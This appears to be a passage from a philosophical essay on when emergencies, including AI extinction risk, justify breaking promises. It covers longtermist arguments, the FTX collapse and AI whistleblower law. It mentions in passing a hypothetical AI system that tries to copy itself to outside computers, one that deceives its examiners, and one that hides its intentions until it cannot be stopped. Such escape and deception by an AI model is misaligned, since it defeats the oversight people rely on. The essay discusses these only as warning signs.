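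Kahn replied that "disaster" has a definite meaning here. A situation is a disaster if letting everyone break the rule in such situations would have better results than forbidding it. Woollard doubts that this definition sets an exact number of victims, because people have to learn the code and would find it very hard to see a great moral difference between fifty victims and forty-nine. An exact line is more useful for a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, which many drivers use every day, than for threats from demons, which few people ever face. Woollard therefore expects the best code to leave some cases unsettled. In those cases it may be wrong to blame a person for either choice, although he may still have to feel a kind of regret.

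This vagueness is not much of a problem for promises. Kahn also argues that every plausible moral theory needs something like a disaster clause, so its vagueness is no reason to prefer a rival theory. A more serious worry is that some disaster is always happening. Hooker himself pointed out that the starvation of innocent people is a disaster, and that donors to the best charities can often save some of them. If that triggers the clause, the son is free to send his father's money to famine relief, and hardly any promise about money will be binding.

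Hooker mainly worried about how much the rule would demand of people, so he limited what they have to sacrifice over a lifetime. That limit does not settle whether they may break promises to help. Woollard more usefully suggests separating a duty to contribute regularly to continuing needs from a duty to make large sacrifices when one is personally involved in a crisis. Personal involvement depends on being nearby, having met the victim, and being the only person who can help. Woollard proposed this distinction to decide how much people must give up, but it also helps with promises. The driver is personally involved with the cyclist, while the son has no such involvement with a distant famine. If people were already starving when the son made his promise, he also cannot claim that circumstances have changed.

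If promises included an exception for distant and continuing needs, it would apply to nearly every promise of money or time, every day, and nobody could count on those promises. An act consequentialist will object that a death is just as bad when it happens far away, which is true but does not show that promises should include the exception.

### Thresholds

Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, have a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, Immanuel Kant endorsed a version of the maxim that Hume had rejected. Many deontologists find this fanatical and prefer "threshold deontology", on which a duty holds until the consequences of observing it become bad enough, and after that the consequences decide. The threshold is the same for every duty on a simple version, but on a sliding scale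 it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less harm to override a promise to meet for lunch than a promise to look after a prisoner's child.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander considers such thresholds "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", as Michael S. Moore (2018) reports in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*. If it is permissible to torture an innocent person to save a thousand lives, it is hard to explain why nine hundred would not be enough. An even stranger result, according to the encyclopedia, is that when the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may become permissible to endanger another person so that one can then kill an innocent person to save them all.

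*Deontology and the Arbitrary* develops the charge by imagining terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone else commits a murder for them. A threshold deontologist refuses if there is one hostage but may agree if there are four hundred. The answer then seems to change at some number, though nothing explains why it should change there, and the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary. Even a wise person would need some basis for judging where the answer changes. On the deontologist's view, the wrongness of murder has nothing to do with its results, so there seems to be no way to measure it against the lives that a murder would save.

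The paper contrasts this with a driver who speeds along an empty road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People disagree about when speeding is excusable, but they know how to discuss it. Speed limits exist to prevent deaths and injuries, and the driver's excuse is that he was also trying to save a life.

Promises, as Hume, Rawls and Scanlon explain them, are more like speed limits than like the prohibition on murder. Each says what promises are for, so we can ask how much security a proposed exception would take away and what people would gain from it. For example, someone can still count on a friend to come to lunch while knowing that drivers stop to help at accidents. The charge of arbitrariness is more serious for Ross, who denied that the duty to keep a promise depends on any such purpose. The other three can compare the lost security with the value of saving a life, though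 they will not get an exact answer.

### Recognising an emergency

None of the three gives tests for an emergency, but their wording suggests some questions a promisor can ask. Someone who relies on the general utilitarian defence need not ask them separately, because the answers matter to her only if they change the total utility.

One factor is how evident the harm is. Hume justified disobedience when public ruin would "evidently" follow from obedience. Hooker likewise ties wrongness to the results people could expect, because it would be ridiculous to blame them for not knowing what would happen. He leaves open whether to go by the expectations of the person acting, the average person or the experts.

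There is a reason not to rely on the promisor's expectations alone when deciding whether a promise still binds. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Rose promises to help with the baptism of Sam's daughter, for the good of the child's soul. Rose then reads Feuerbach, becomes an atheist, and thinks the promise has lost its point. She still has to help if Sam, knowing Feuerbach's arguments, can reasonably continue to believe that baptism does good. Something similar seems right for emergencies. If a promisor foresees a disaster and the promisee, who has the same evidence, reasonably does not, he should try to persuade her before he breaks his word.

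A promisor can ask for release only if there is time, and in an emergency he usually has to act before he can speak to anyone. If he has time to call, he should ask. If he could easily have asked but chose not to, he will have trouble convincing anyone that he had no alternative. The promisee's refusal does not always settle the matter, since a friend who insists on lunch while a cyclist bleeds in the road is being unreasonable. But if a reasonable promisee refuses, she probably never understood the promise to include that exception.

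People seldom state the exceptions they have in mind when they make a promise. As Ross wrote in a passage that Riedener and Schwind quote, "conversation would be very tedious" if they did. To test whether an exception was understood, one can imagine the promisor stating it at the start. Adding "unless somebody needs an ambulance" to "I'll be there at one" takes almost nothing away from the promise, whereas adding "unless I find a better use for the afternoon" leaves very little of it.

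How serious the harm must be also depends on the promise, as it does in Hooker's code. A sprained wrist might excuse missing a casual lunch, but it would not excuse a surgeon who had promised to perform an operation.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the emergency justifies an exception. When Rawls discussed the hanging of an innocent man, he insisted on knowing who would decide and by what authority. A promisor in an emergency usually has to decide alone, and he may want to get out of the promise anyway. People judge unreliably when they have a stake in the answer. Hooker mentions that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. An exception is therefore safer when other people can check afterwards whether the emergency was real.

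### The cyclist and a remote chance

The driver who stops for the cyclist is clearly released from her promise. She can see that he is hurt, he may die if she leaves him, and no one else is on the road. Asking her friend first would have taken time, but she can call once the cyclist is safe. Her friend would have been shocked if she had driven past, and can check her story with the ambulance crew.

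If paramedics were already treating the man, the driver would have no reason to stay, however serious his injuries were. The accident would then not excuse her for missing lunch.

Now suppose the driver is a biologist and there is no cyclist. She calculates that if she works through lunch, she has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an epidemic that would kill ten million people, which works out to ten lives saved on average. An act consequentialist who goes by expected results would consider staying at her desk more important than saving the cyclist.

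An epidemic on that scale would be far worse than one death on the road, so the biologist's case is serious enough, but it does badly on the other questions. Her figure is a guess that nobody can check. If the true chance is one in a billion, she expects to save a hundredth of a life, and she probably could not tell that chance from the one she guessed. She also has plenty of time to ring her friend, who may well tell her to stay and work. If her friend says no, she can work in the evening. Most importantly, the same calculation would apply every day, so the exception would cover every lunch she promised to attend.

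Keeping an ordinary promise can involve a remote chance of disaster. Anyone who drives to a promised lunch has some chance of killing a pedestrian, but people do not treat that as a reason to stay at home. The encyclopedia raises the opposite problem, which is whether someone may go for a scenic drive if traffic might make her miss a promised lunch. How deontologists should handle such risks is still an open question.

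However, a low probability of disaster does not always rule out an excuse. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam may miss a promised lunch to report it, even if the dam will almost certainly hold. People expect engineers to treat even a small chance of a dam bursting as urgent, and other engineers can inspect the crack. The exception also rarely applies, because people seldom find such cracks.

A rule consequentialist cannot reject the biologist's exception just because her chance of preventing an epidemic is tiny. Suppose a million biologists each break one lunch appointment for the same reason, and that all their estimates are correct and independent of one another. On average they prevent one epidemic, so they save ten million lives and miss a million lunches. A rule permitting this would be well worth having. To reject it, he has to argue that people are too bad at estimating such chances,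 or that they could achieve nearly as much by asking to be released from the promise. Both arguments are convincing for lunches. They would be weaker if the biologist had good evidence for her figure and the promisee had some interest of her own in refusing. Since Rawls also justified practices by their results, he would have to answer in much the same way.

### What the promisor still owes

The driver was right to help the cyclist, but her friend has been sitting alone in a restaurant for an hour. Woodard describes a series of cases in which someone has promised to celebrate a friend's birthday and can prevent a harm only by breaking the promise. The harm is tiny in the first case and disastrous in the last. Woodard argues that the promisor has a reason to keep the promise in every case, even when the harm outweighs it. A rule about disasters specifies when another reason comes first, but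 it does not cancel the promise.

Ross's view explains more easily than Rawls's why a driver who misses a promised lunch because of an emergency should still apologise. If the full rule of promising already contains an exception for emergencies, as it does for Rawls, the driver has not broken the rule and may wonder why she should apologise. Rawls could answer that a practice also has rules for people who use its defences. Anyone who has learned to make promises knows that she should explain missing lunch even when she has a good excuse.

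She should first let her friend know, as soon as she can without neglecting the cyclist. If she rings from the roadside, her friend can order food or go home. A warning can occasionally save the whole purpose of a promise. In one of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Eve promises to wear her red jacket to a rally so that Joel can find her in the crowd. She may wear an equally bright yellow coat instead, as long as she tells him in time.

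The driver also owes her friend an explanation, so that her friend can judge whether it really was an emergency. Expecting to explain themselves gives promisors some protection against the weakness Hume warned about, because they have a reason to consider beforehand how their excuse will sound. If the driver hopes that her friend will never find out what she did, she probably suspects that her friend would not accept her excuse.

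Riedener and Schwind argue that when a promisor can't keep a promise, what else she owes depends on the reason she communicated in making it. If that reason still applies, she should do the next best thing, even if she was not at fault. For example, Norah promises to return Oscar's book by Saturday because he wants it back. Helen steals it from Norah's room on Friday and brings it back on Sunday. Norah has done nothing wrong, but she still has to give Oscar the book on Sunday.

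The driver should therefore suggest another day for lunch. If her friend wanted advice before a job interview that afternoon, lunch next week would be too late, and a phone call before the interview would be better. If the interview is already over, she can only apologise and perhaps pay for the meal her friend ordered.

The same idea applies to a promise to someone who has died. Suppose the son had to spend part of his father's estate on emergency surgery for his sister. He could not warn his father or explain himself, but his father's reasons for wanting the estate handled a certain way would still hold. The son should therefore follow the plan with the remaining money and replace what he spent when he can.

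## Whether the stakes of AI justify breaking promises

The biologist who skips a promised lunch for a tiny chance of stopping an epidemic is an invented case, but some people who work on artificial intelligence think they face similar choices every week. They believe that AI systems much more capable than people could kill everyone, and that what they do with their own time and money slightly affects whether this happens. An argument for breaking promises on these grounds needs four premises:

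1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction, or help to prevent it.
2. Breaking a certain promise would make extinction slightly less likely.
3. Even a slight reduction in the probability of extinction is worth more than keeping an ordinary promise.
4. A promisor ought to do whatever has the best expected results.

If all four premises are true, the promisor ought to break the promise. Hume, Rawls and Scanlon would reject the fourth, whatever they thought about AI. Act consequentialists accept it, so whether they think the promise should be broken depends on the other three.

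### What a donation might do

Suppose the woman who gives a tenth of her income to the same hospital every year has promised it next year's tenth, $10,000, which will pay for equipment that saves one life. She then reads *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the most important effects of many present choices are those on the far future. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning extinction or something comparably bad.

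If smaller sums have proportional effects, her $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. About eight billion people are alive, so the money would save 0.8 of a life on average, slightly less than the hospital would. But extinction would also prevent all future lives. If there would otherwise be 100 trillion future people, a figure Greaves and MacAskill treat as very low, the same chance is worth 10,000 lives. She would then need to value her promise at nearly 10,000 lives to keep it.

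The result depends heavily on guesses about events that nobody has ever observed. Greaves and MacAskill also work out a pessimistic case with 100 trillion future people, a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, and $1 billion that removes only 0.001 percent of that risk. On those figures her $10,000 saves a tenth of a life, 100,000 times less than in the earlier case, and the hospital should have it. They consider this combination of figures unreasonable, but they admit that the issue is contentious.

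A sceptic about the third premise may accept the figures and still refuse to act on such small chances. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. They call this worry one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that a rule against such gambles has strange results too. Someone can move from the certain rescue to the gamble through many small steps, each of which lowers the chance of success very slightly and makes the prize much larger. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to refuse one of these steps, however large its prize.

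They also point out that people wear seat belts against risks of about one in a million, and that society as a whole can change the odds by far more than that. But they concede that the matter is less clear for one donor, whose chance of making a difference is one in ten billion. Individuals or small groups make most promises, so the argument for breaking them usually depends on the smallest probabilities.

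### From high stakes to duties

Greaves and MacAskill argue, without assuming act consequentialism, that a person ought to choose a nearly best option when three conditions hold: the stakes are very high, "there are no serious side-constraints", and the person would give up comparatively little that she is normally free to keep. A side-constraint is a moral limit on what people may do even for a good result. They think their argument holds for choosing a career or a charity to support, because neither choice normally requires violating a side-constraint.

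Greaves and MacAskill made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the argument. Mogensen reports in *Staking Our Future* that they held constraints "tend to be insignificant in comparison" when the stakes are high. On that principle, the woman should obviously redirect the money. In the 2021 version, they leave open whether a promise to a hospital is a serious side-constraint, but they do say that comparatively minor constraints give way when a huge amount is at stake. Someone who considers an ordinary promise minor can therefore use their argument to justify breaking it.

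*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 2021 principle "extremely modest" and points out that many people who believe in side-constraints already accept a stronger claim, that high enough stakes can override even the most serious constraints. On that view, a promise to a hospital could hardly still be binding if breaking it would really save 10,000 lives.

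Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting the principle in its earlier form. One objection is that a great many tiny benefits may make an outcome much better without giving anyone a strong reason to bring it about. Heikkinen likewise finds that the principle conflicts with views on which small benefits to different people should not be added up. Scanlon, who holds such a view, would compare what the hospital's patient loses with what each possible beneficiary gains, and a one-in-ten-billion improvement in anyone's chances is a very small gain.

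Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also rule out duties that people plausibly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly improve any particular person's prospects, yet he may have had a duty to fight. They concede in a note that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. None of the examples involves breaking a promise either. The Briton's case shows that tiny benefits to many people can create a duty, but a man with a duty to enlist may still have no right to take his neighbour's savings for the war effort.

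Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view justifies atrocities, partly because an alternative nearly always exists that does about as much long-term good. They suggest that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. This reply helps less with promises about money. The woman could give the AI charity another $10,000 from her savings and leave the hospital's share alone, but a strict maximiser would tell her to do that and redirect the hospital's money as well.

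### When the promisor may be wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, replied to this sort of reasoning in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argued that people evolved to believe they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. A selfish act can therefore look exactly like a generous one to the person doing it. For this reason, Yudkowsky endorsed a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when the tribe really would benefit. If the rule made an exception for real benefits, everybody who broke it would claim the exception.

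He made the point about error more bluntly in *Ethical Injunctions*, which tells people never to murder an innocent person who has helped them, even if it is the right thing to do, because they are far more likely to be mistaken than right. Dickens (2025), a utilitarian, draws a similar conclusion in *Wartime ethics is weird*: "Even utilitarians should obey moral rules, because your brain is trying to trick you."

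A little algebra shows how far this appeal to fallibility goes. Let *p* be the probability that a promisor is right when she judges that a breach would be best. If she is right, the breach gains *G*; if she is wrong, it costs *C*. Breaking the promise then has the better expected result when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose *G* is 10 lives and *C* is 1 life. The woman should break the promise only if *p* is above one in eleven (about 9 percent). If *G* is instead the 10,000 lives from the earlier calculation, *p* only has to exceed one in 10,001. She could expect to be wrong 9,998 times out of 10,000 and still do better, on average, by breaking her promise to the hospital. For any fixed value of *p*, a large enough gain defeats the appeal to fallibility.

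The appeal survives if *p* falls as the gain grows, and there are reasons to think it does. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against a long run of results. A person who considers many possible breaches will also tend to act on those she has most overestimated, because those look best. But *p* has to fall fast enough to offset the growth in *G*. If it halves whenever *G* doubles, *pG* stays the same and higher stakes do not strengthen the case for a breach. If it halves only when *G* quadruples, *pG* keeps growing and eventually outweighs the reasons to keep the promise.

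*C* may grow too. Somebody who breaks a promise in order to make AI safer could make it more dangerous, for example by starting a race or discrediting the people who warned about it. If a mistake would raise the probability of extinction by as much as success would lower it, *C* equals *G* and the two cancel out of the inequality. The promisor then needs a better than even chance of being right, whether a thousand lives are at stake or a trillion. This reply is better than a general warning about human weakness because it gives the stakes as much weight as the argument for exceptions does, but it still permits breaking the promise when *p* is 0.51.

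Yudkowsky's own version is further limited because his evidence concerns people who stand to gain power, whereas the woman gains nothing by switching charities. He also called his rule consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up", and said he would not endorse it for a society of AIs with well-calibrated estimates. Such AIs, like Hare's archangel, would not need the rule.

### When the promisor is right

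If *p* equals 1, the loss from error drops out of the inequality, any gain favours a breach, and fallibility is no longer a reason to keep the promise. Rawls's objection is unaffected, because on his account a promisor has no defence even if she is right about the totals. The hospital wanted a promise so that it could order the equipment without predicting how her comparison would come out, and it has that interest even if she never makes a mistake.

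On Rawls's account, the size of *G* can matter only by supporting a plea that keeping the promise would have extremely severe consequences. A promisor could certainly make that plea if keeping his promise were sure to lead to extinction.

Yudkowsky came closer to Rawls a week after his essay on ends and means. In *Prices or Bindings?* (2008), he considered a serial killer who confesses to a priest and plans to kill again. He thought the priest should keep the secret, because the killer came only on the understanding that a priest never tells, and the visit gives the priest a chance to dissuade him. The killer would never have gone to a psychiatrist who might make an exception "just this once". Yudkowsky then imagined someone who confesses to a plan to wipe out humanity, and did not find it obvious that even this confidence should be broken. People will not believe someone when the world is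 at stake if they can guess that he would lie to save it.

This argument does not depend on bad judgement, but it goes further than Rawls, Hume or Scanlon. All three would have thought it excessive to say "I would not break my word even to save humanity", a remark that Yudkowsky defended and attributed to the philosopher Fichte. The argument also works only to the extent that other people can tell what the promisor would do, and the father in the estate case could not.

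Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to deal with that gap in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He chooses the act with the best consequences, but pretends that choosing an act causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it. When he considers breaking a promise, he counts the harm that would have followed if the promisee had known all along that he would break it. The son would have to count the distress his father would have felt if he had learned on his deathbed what would happen to the estate, even though his father in fact died content.

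Christiano argued that secrecy protects a promise-breaker less than it seems to. Suppose Alice has a 50 percent chance of catching Bob in one kind of bad behaviour and a 5 percent chance of catching him in another. If she catches him in the second kind, she may reasonably lower her opinion of him ten times as much, partly because she has so few chances to observe it. Bob's expected loss is then the same in both cases. Christiano accepted that this argument fails if nobody could ever find out or guess, but he thought such cases were extremely rare.

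On Christiano's account, though, a promise "just gets tallied up like any other cost or benefit". The hospital would have ordered nothing if it had known the woman might switch. That would be a real loss, but a far smaller one than 10,000 lives. Christiano's test therefore gives promises much more weight, but it keeps the comparison of costs and benefits that Rawls removed. In a comment about six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the test, but said that his earlier attempts to justify all moral norms in consequentialist terms had involved some motivated reasoning and philosophical error.

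*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises the related doubt that people may be suspicious of someone who values integrity only for its results. They more readily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids lies to protect a reputation. If so, a consequentialist who wants others to rely on her has a reason to stop thinking about promises in consequentialist terms. She might manage this, but if she kept checking whether the change was worthwhile, she would still be thinking in those terms.

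### A movement of maximisers

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and many of them work on the risks of AI. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leading funders, published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) two months before the movement's biggest scandal. He asked whether utilitarianism implies that people should keep their promises or break them when doing so would "free us up to pursue our current best-guess actions". He thought the answer was at best unclear.

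Karnofsky thought the uncertainty was itself dangerous. If 80 percent of the utilitarians in the movement concluded that their theory supports integrity and 20 percent concluded that it does not, he expected the community to be unusually dishonest. He also feared that the 20 percent would weaken everyone else's reasons for acting with integrity, since integrity works better where it is common. Joint work could suffer severely. If a project needs five people to keep their word, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so, all five will keep it only about a third of the time.

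Karnofsky thought that members of the movement mostly had high integrity despite utilitarianism, and he credited this to their moderation and ordinary mix of values. His argument resembles Hume's comparison of justice to a vault, because it makes the value of each person's honesty depend on the honesty of the rest. But he was describing what happens when many people reason like maximisers. A single maximiser among reliable people could accept his whole argument and still make a private exception.

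### What the collapse of FTX shows

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' deposits missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and had spoken of making money to give it away. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

FTX had promised to keep its customers' deposits safe, and they had relied on that promise. The case shows that Karnofsky's worry was realistic. A person who talks about doing the most good can also betray people on a huge scale, and the talk may make others slower to suspect him. The case also shows how *C* can spread. Customers lost access to their money, charities lost grants they were counting on, and people who had never dealt with FTX lost some of their reputation for honesty. Karnofsky later wrote that he would make the reassuring part of his essay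 less reassuring.

The collapse does not show that Bankman-Fried took the money because of a calculation about the greatest good. Ambition, carelessness and a taste for gambling could explain much of what he did. One collapse also cannot show how often such judgements are wrong, because a breach that succeeded in secret would never make the news. An act consequentialist can condemn the fraud as easily as anyone else, because its results were terrible. A more revealing test of that view is a case in which the bets paid off, the customers never noticed, and the profits went to preventing extinction. For Rawls and Scanlon, the customers would still have a complaint.

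In December 2025, Dickens debated this question with a commenter, Jackson Wagner, beneath Dickens's essay. Wagner argued that a state can be justified in conscripting people for a defensive war, because everyone may prefer that the country fight while each person prefers to flee. Dickens asked whether the same reasoning would have let FTX "conscript" its users' money for global health, though he did not think this accurately described what FTX had done. Wagner replied that conscription serves the group it coerces, whereas FTX's customers would have paid for benefits to others. He added that taxes follow public laws that voters can change, but nobody told FTX's customers anything until the money was gone. Rawls made this second point when he asked who would have the authority to hang an innocent man. It also applies to an AI researcher who privately decides that the emergency is grave enough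 to cancel what she owes her colleagues.

Others have resisted the conclusion that consequentialists should simply stop calculating. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche*, an essay from October 2025, objects to the label "naive consequentialist," which is often used for people who ignore the indirect effects of their acts. The objection is fair, because a promisor who has counted the damage to trust and still finds that a breach would be best is not naive in that sense, and calling her naive does not address her reasoning.

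### Would a breach change anything?

Yudkowsky has since attacked the second premise in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he published after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and critics had said that anyone who believes this must favour violence. He replied that violence would not work, because if one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher stopped, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. In his view, only an international ban, enforced by states under predictable rules, could prevent the disaster.

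Many breaches of promise would be just as futile. An engineer who breaks a commitment to one AI company will probably delay the field very little. But the argument does not cover every breach, because someone might help bring about the ban Yudkowsky wants by breaking a promise. And if success requires a certain number of contributions, each has a small chance of being decisive, as a single vote does. Yudkowsky has good reason to say that violence would harm his cause, but that is a claim about particular acts, and someone has to make it again for each new proposal.

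Some of his readers did not accept even the claim about violence. One commenter argued that states sometimes suppress the means of holding others to account, and that nobody should expect people without recourse to refrain from self-defence. The justification here is the lack of a remedy, so the argument has little force for a promisor who could ask for release, refuse to make further promises or argue in public, but has tried none of these.

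### An exception that is always available

Suppose a researcher expects her 40-year career, about 10,000 working days, to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. Each day's work then lowers it by one in ten billion, which saves an expected 0.8 lives if only people now alive count, or 10,000 if 100 trillion future people count too. She has promised to spend Saturday helping a friend move house. Her estimate may be modest by the standards of her field, but no promise of a day's help could outweigh the lives she expects to save by working that day instead.

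Like the biologist, she would fail most of the tests for an emergency, and the worst problem is again that her excuse applies every day until she retires. If her friend understands how she reasons, he will hire a van and two other people instead of relying on her.

She might answer that she will keep such promises anyway, because rest and friendship make her a better researcher. But then she will help her friend on Saturday only if she still believes that. Like the promisor who recalculates every month, she has never been committed to anyone.

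Her colleagues are worse off than her friend, because their dealings with her concern the work itself. Suppose two AI companies promise each other not to train a more powerful model for six months. The leaders of each are sincere, and each group believes that its own company is the more careful one and that the world will be safer if it stays ahead. After a month, both conclude that breaking the promise would reduce the risk of extinction. They cannot both be right about who is more careful, so across the two companies *p* is at most one half. And if each foresees how the other will reason, neither can rely on the agreement. They are in the same position as Hume's farmers, except that each also cares about what happens to everyone else. A reliable promise would be more valuable to them because the stakes are high, but they cannot make one if high stakes justify breaking it.

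People who take extinction seriously still argue about moral limits. *What Deontological Bars?* discusses whether one moral prohibition rules out supporting the less dangerous of several AI companies, and whether another rules out certain kinds of mass activism. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that such a prohibition applies only to someone whose own beliefs about the risk make the act wrong. That may be the right way to decide whether to blame someone for taking a job, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a promise binds. The promise would lapse whenever the promisor became sufficiently alarmed about AI, and a promisee who thinks the risk is small could neither foresee nor verify this.

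### Real emergencies

The best reply is that some emergencies are real. An engineer has promised her manager to start a training run on Monday. On Sunday she finds that the safeguards have failed and that the system has already tried to copy itself to outside computers. No sensible practice of promising would require her to start the run. Doing so would directly cause the damage, other engineers can check the logs, and she can explain the delay to her manager within the hour. Hume, Rawls and Scanlon could all release her from the promise without estimating the number of future people.

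A defender of exceptions can add that evidence of danger may come too late. Yudkowsky warns that people may get only one attempt at controlling a superhuman system, and that such a system might hide its intentions until it could no longer be stopped. If so, a practice that excused people from their promises only when the danger was evident would forbid every response that could still succeed, and it would be a bad practice by Rawls's own standard.

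This is a strong argument for changing what counts as an emergency. People who work with AI could agree on warning signs comparable to a crack in a dam, such as a failed safety test or a system caught deceiving its examiners. An exception based on these signs can apply even when the probability of disaster is fairly small. Promises would still be worth having, because the exception would depend on an uncommon finding that others can inspect. Promisors can also state the exception in advance. A company that agrees to share its computers "unless a safety test fails" has promised less than one that adds no condition, but its partner knows the condition from the start.

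The argument supports someone much less if her only evidence is her own estimate of what her work is worth. She can decline to promise, ask to be released, or try to persuade others that the practice should change. The hardest cases lie between hers and the engineer's. In these, the promisor has strong evidence of danger, but the promisee refuses to release her and the promise prevents her from showing the evidence to anyone who could check it.

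## Confidentiality promises at AI companies

A promise of secrecy can stop the person who made it from showing her evidence to anyone who could check it. Suppose a safety tester at a Californian AI company agreed to keep its information confidential when she joined. She finds that the company's next model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Her managers read her results and decide to release the model anyway. She thinks a newspaper story would make them call off the release.

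The tester is hypothetical, but AI employees have had to choose between staying silent and warning people since at least 2024. Legislators have begun to limit what companies can make employees keep secret.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreements barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

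The papers combined a promise to keep the company's information secret with a promise not to disparage it. A company has obvious reasons to protect its technical secrets, but it is harder to see why it needs to stop former employees from ever criticising it, even over facts everybody knows.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, broke no promise, because he refused to sign the agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

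Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and should have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company released most former employees from their promises not to disparage it. It also told them it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed.

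People released from the ban on criticism still could not reveal confidential information. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

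The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and let employees criticise openly. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Like Rawls's reformers, they argued in public for new terms that would apply to everyone.

### What the law protects in late 2026

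California's legislature addressed part of this complaint with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from telling certain people about certain dangers, and may not retaliate against her for telling them.

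A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the tester qualifies. An accountant who saw her results would not, though he could still report a violation of SB 53 under an older California law. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics complained that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

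The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The tester's results fit this definition well.

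She may take them to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers or private safety groups. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, but need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. If the company fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

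The largest developers must also comply with the safety plans they publish. If the tester's company had said in its plan that it would not release a model with this capability, releasing it would violate the act, and she could then report the company.

European law gives workers more choice about whom to tell. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors and former workers as well as employees, and they cannot sign their rights away. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Workers can report internally or to an authority. They may also go public if nobody takes appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. But the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires developers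 of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a European tester could probably argue that releasing the virus-making model was a breach.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. The bill would protect former employees and contractors who report security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to a serious danger. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would need only to act in good faith, not to prove that anyone broke the law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss among those who could receive a report. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the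 job back with double back pay.

BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October 2026. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add protection for public disclosure when reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

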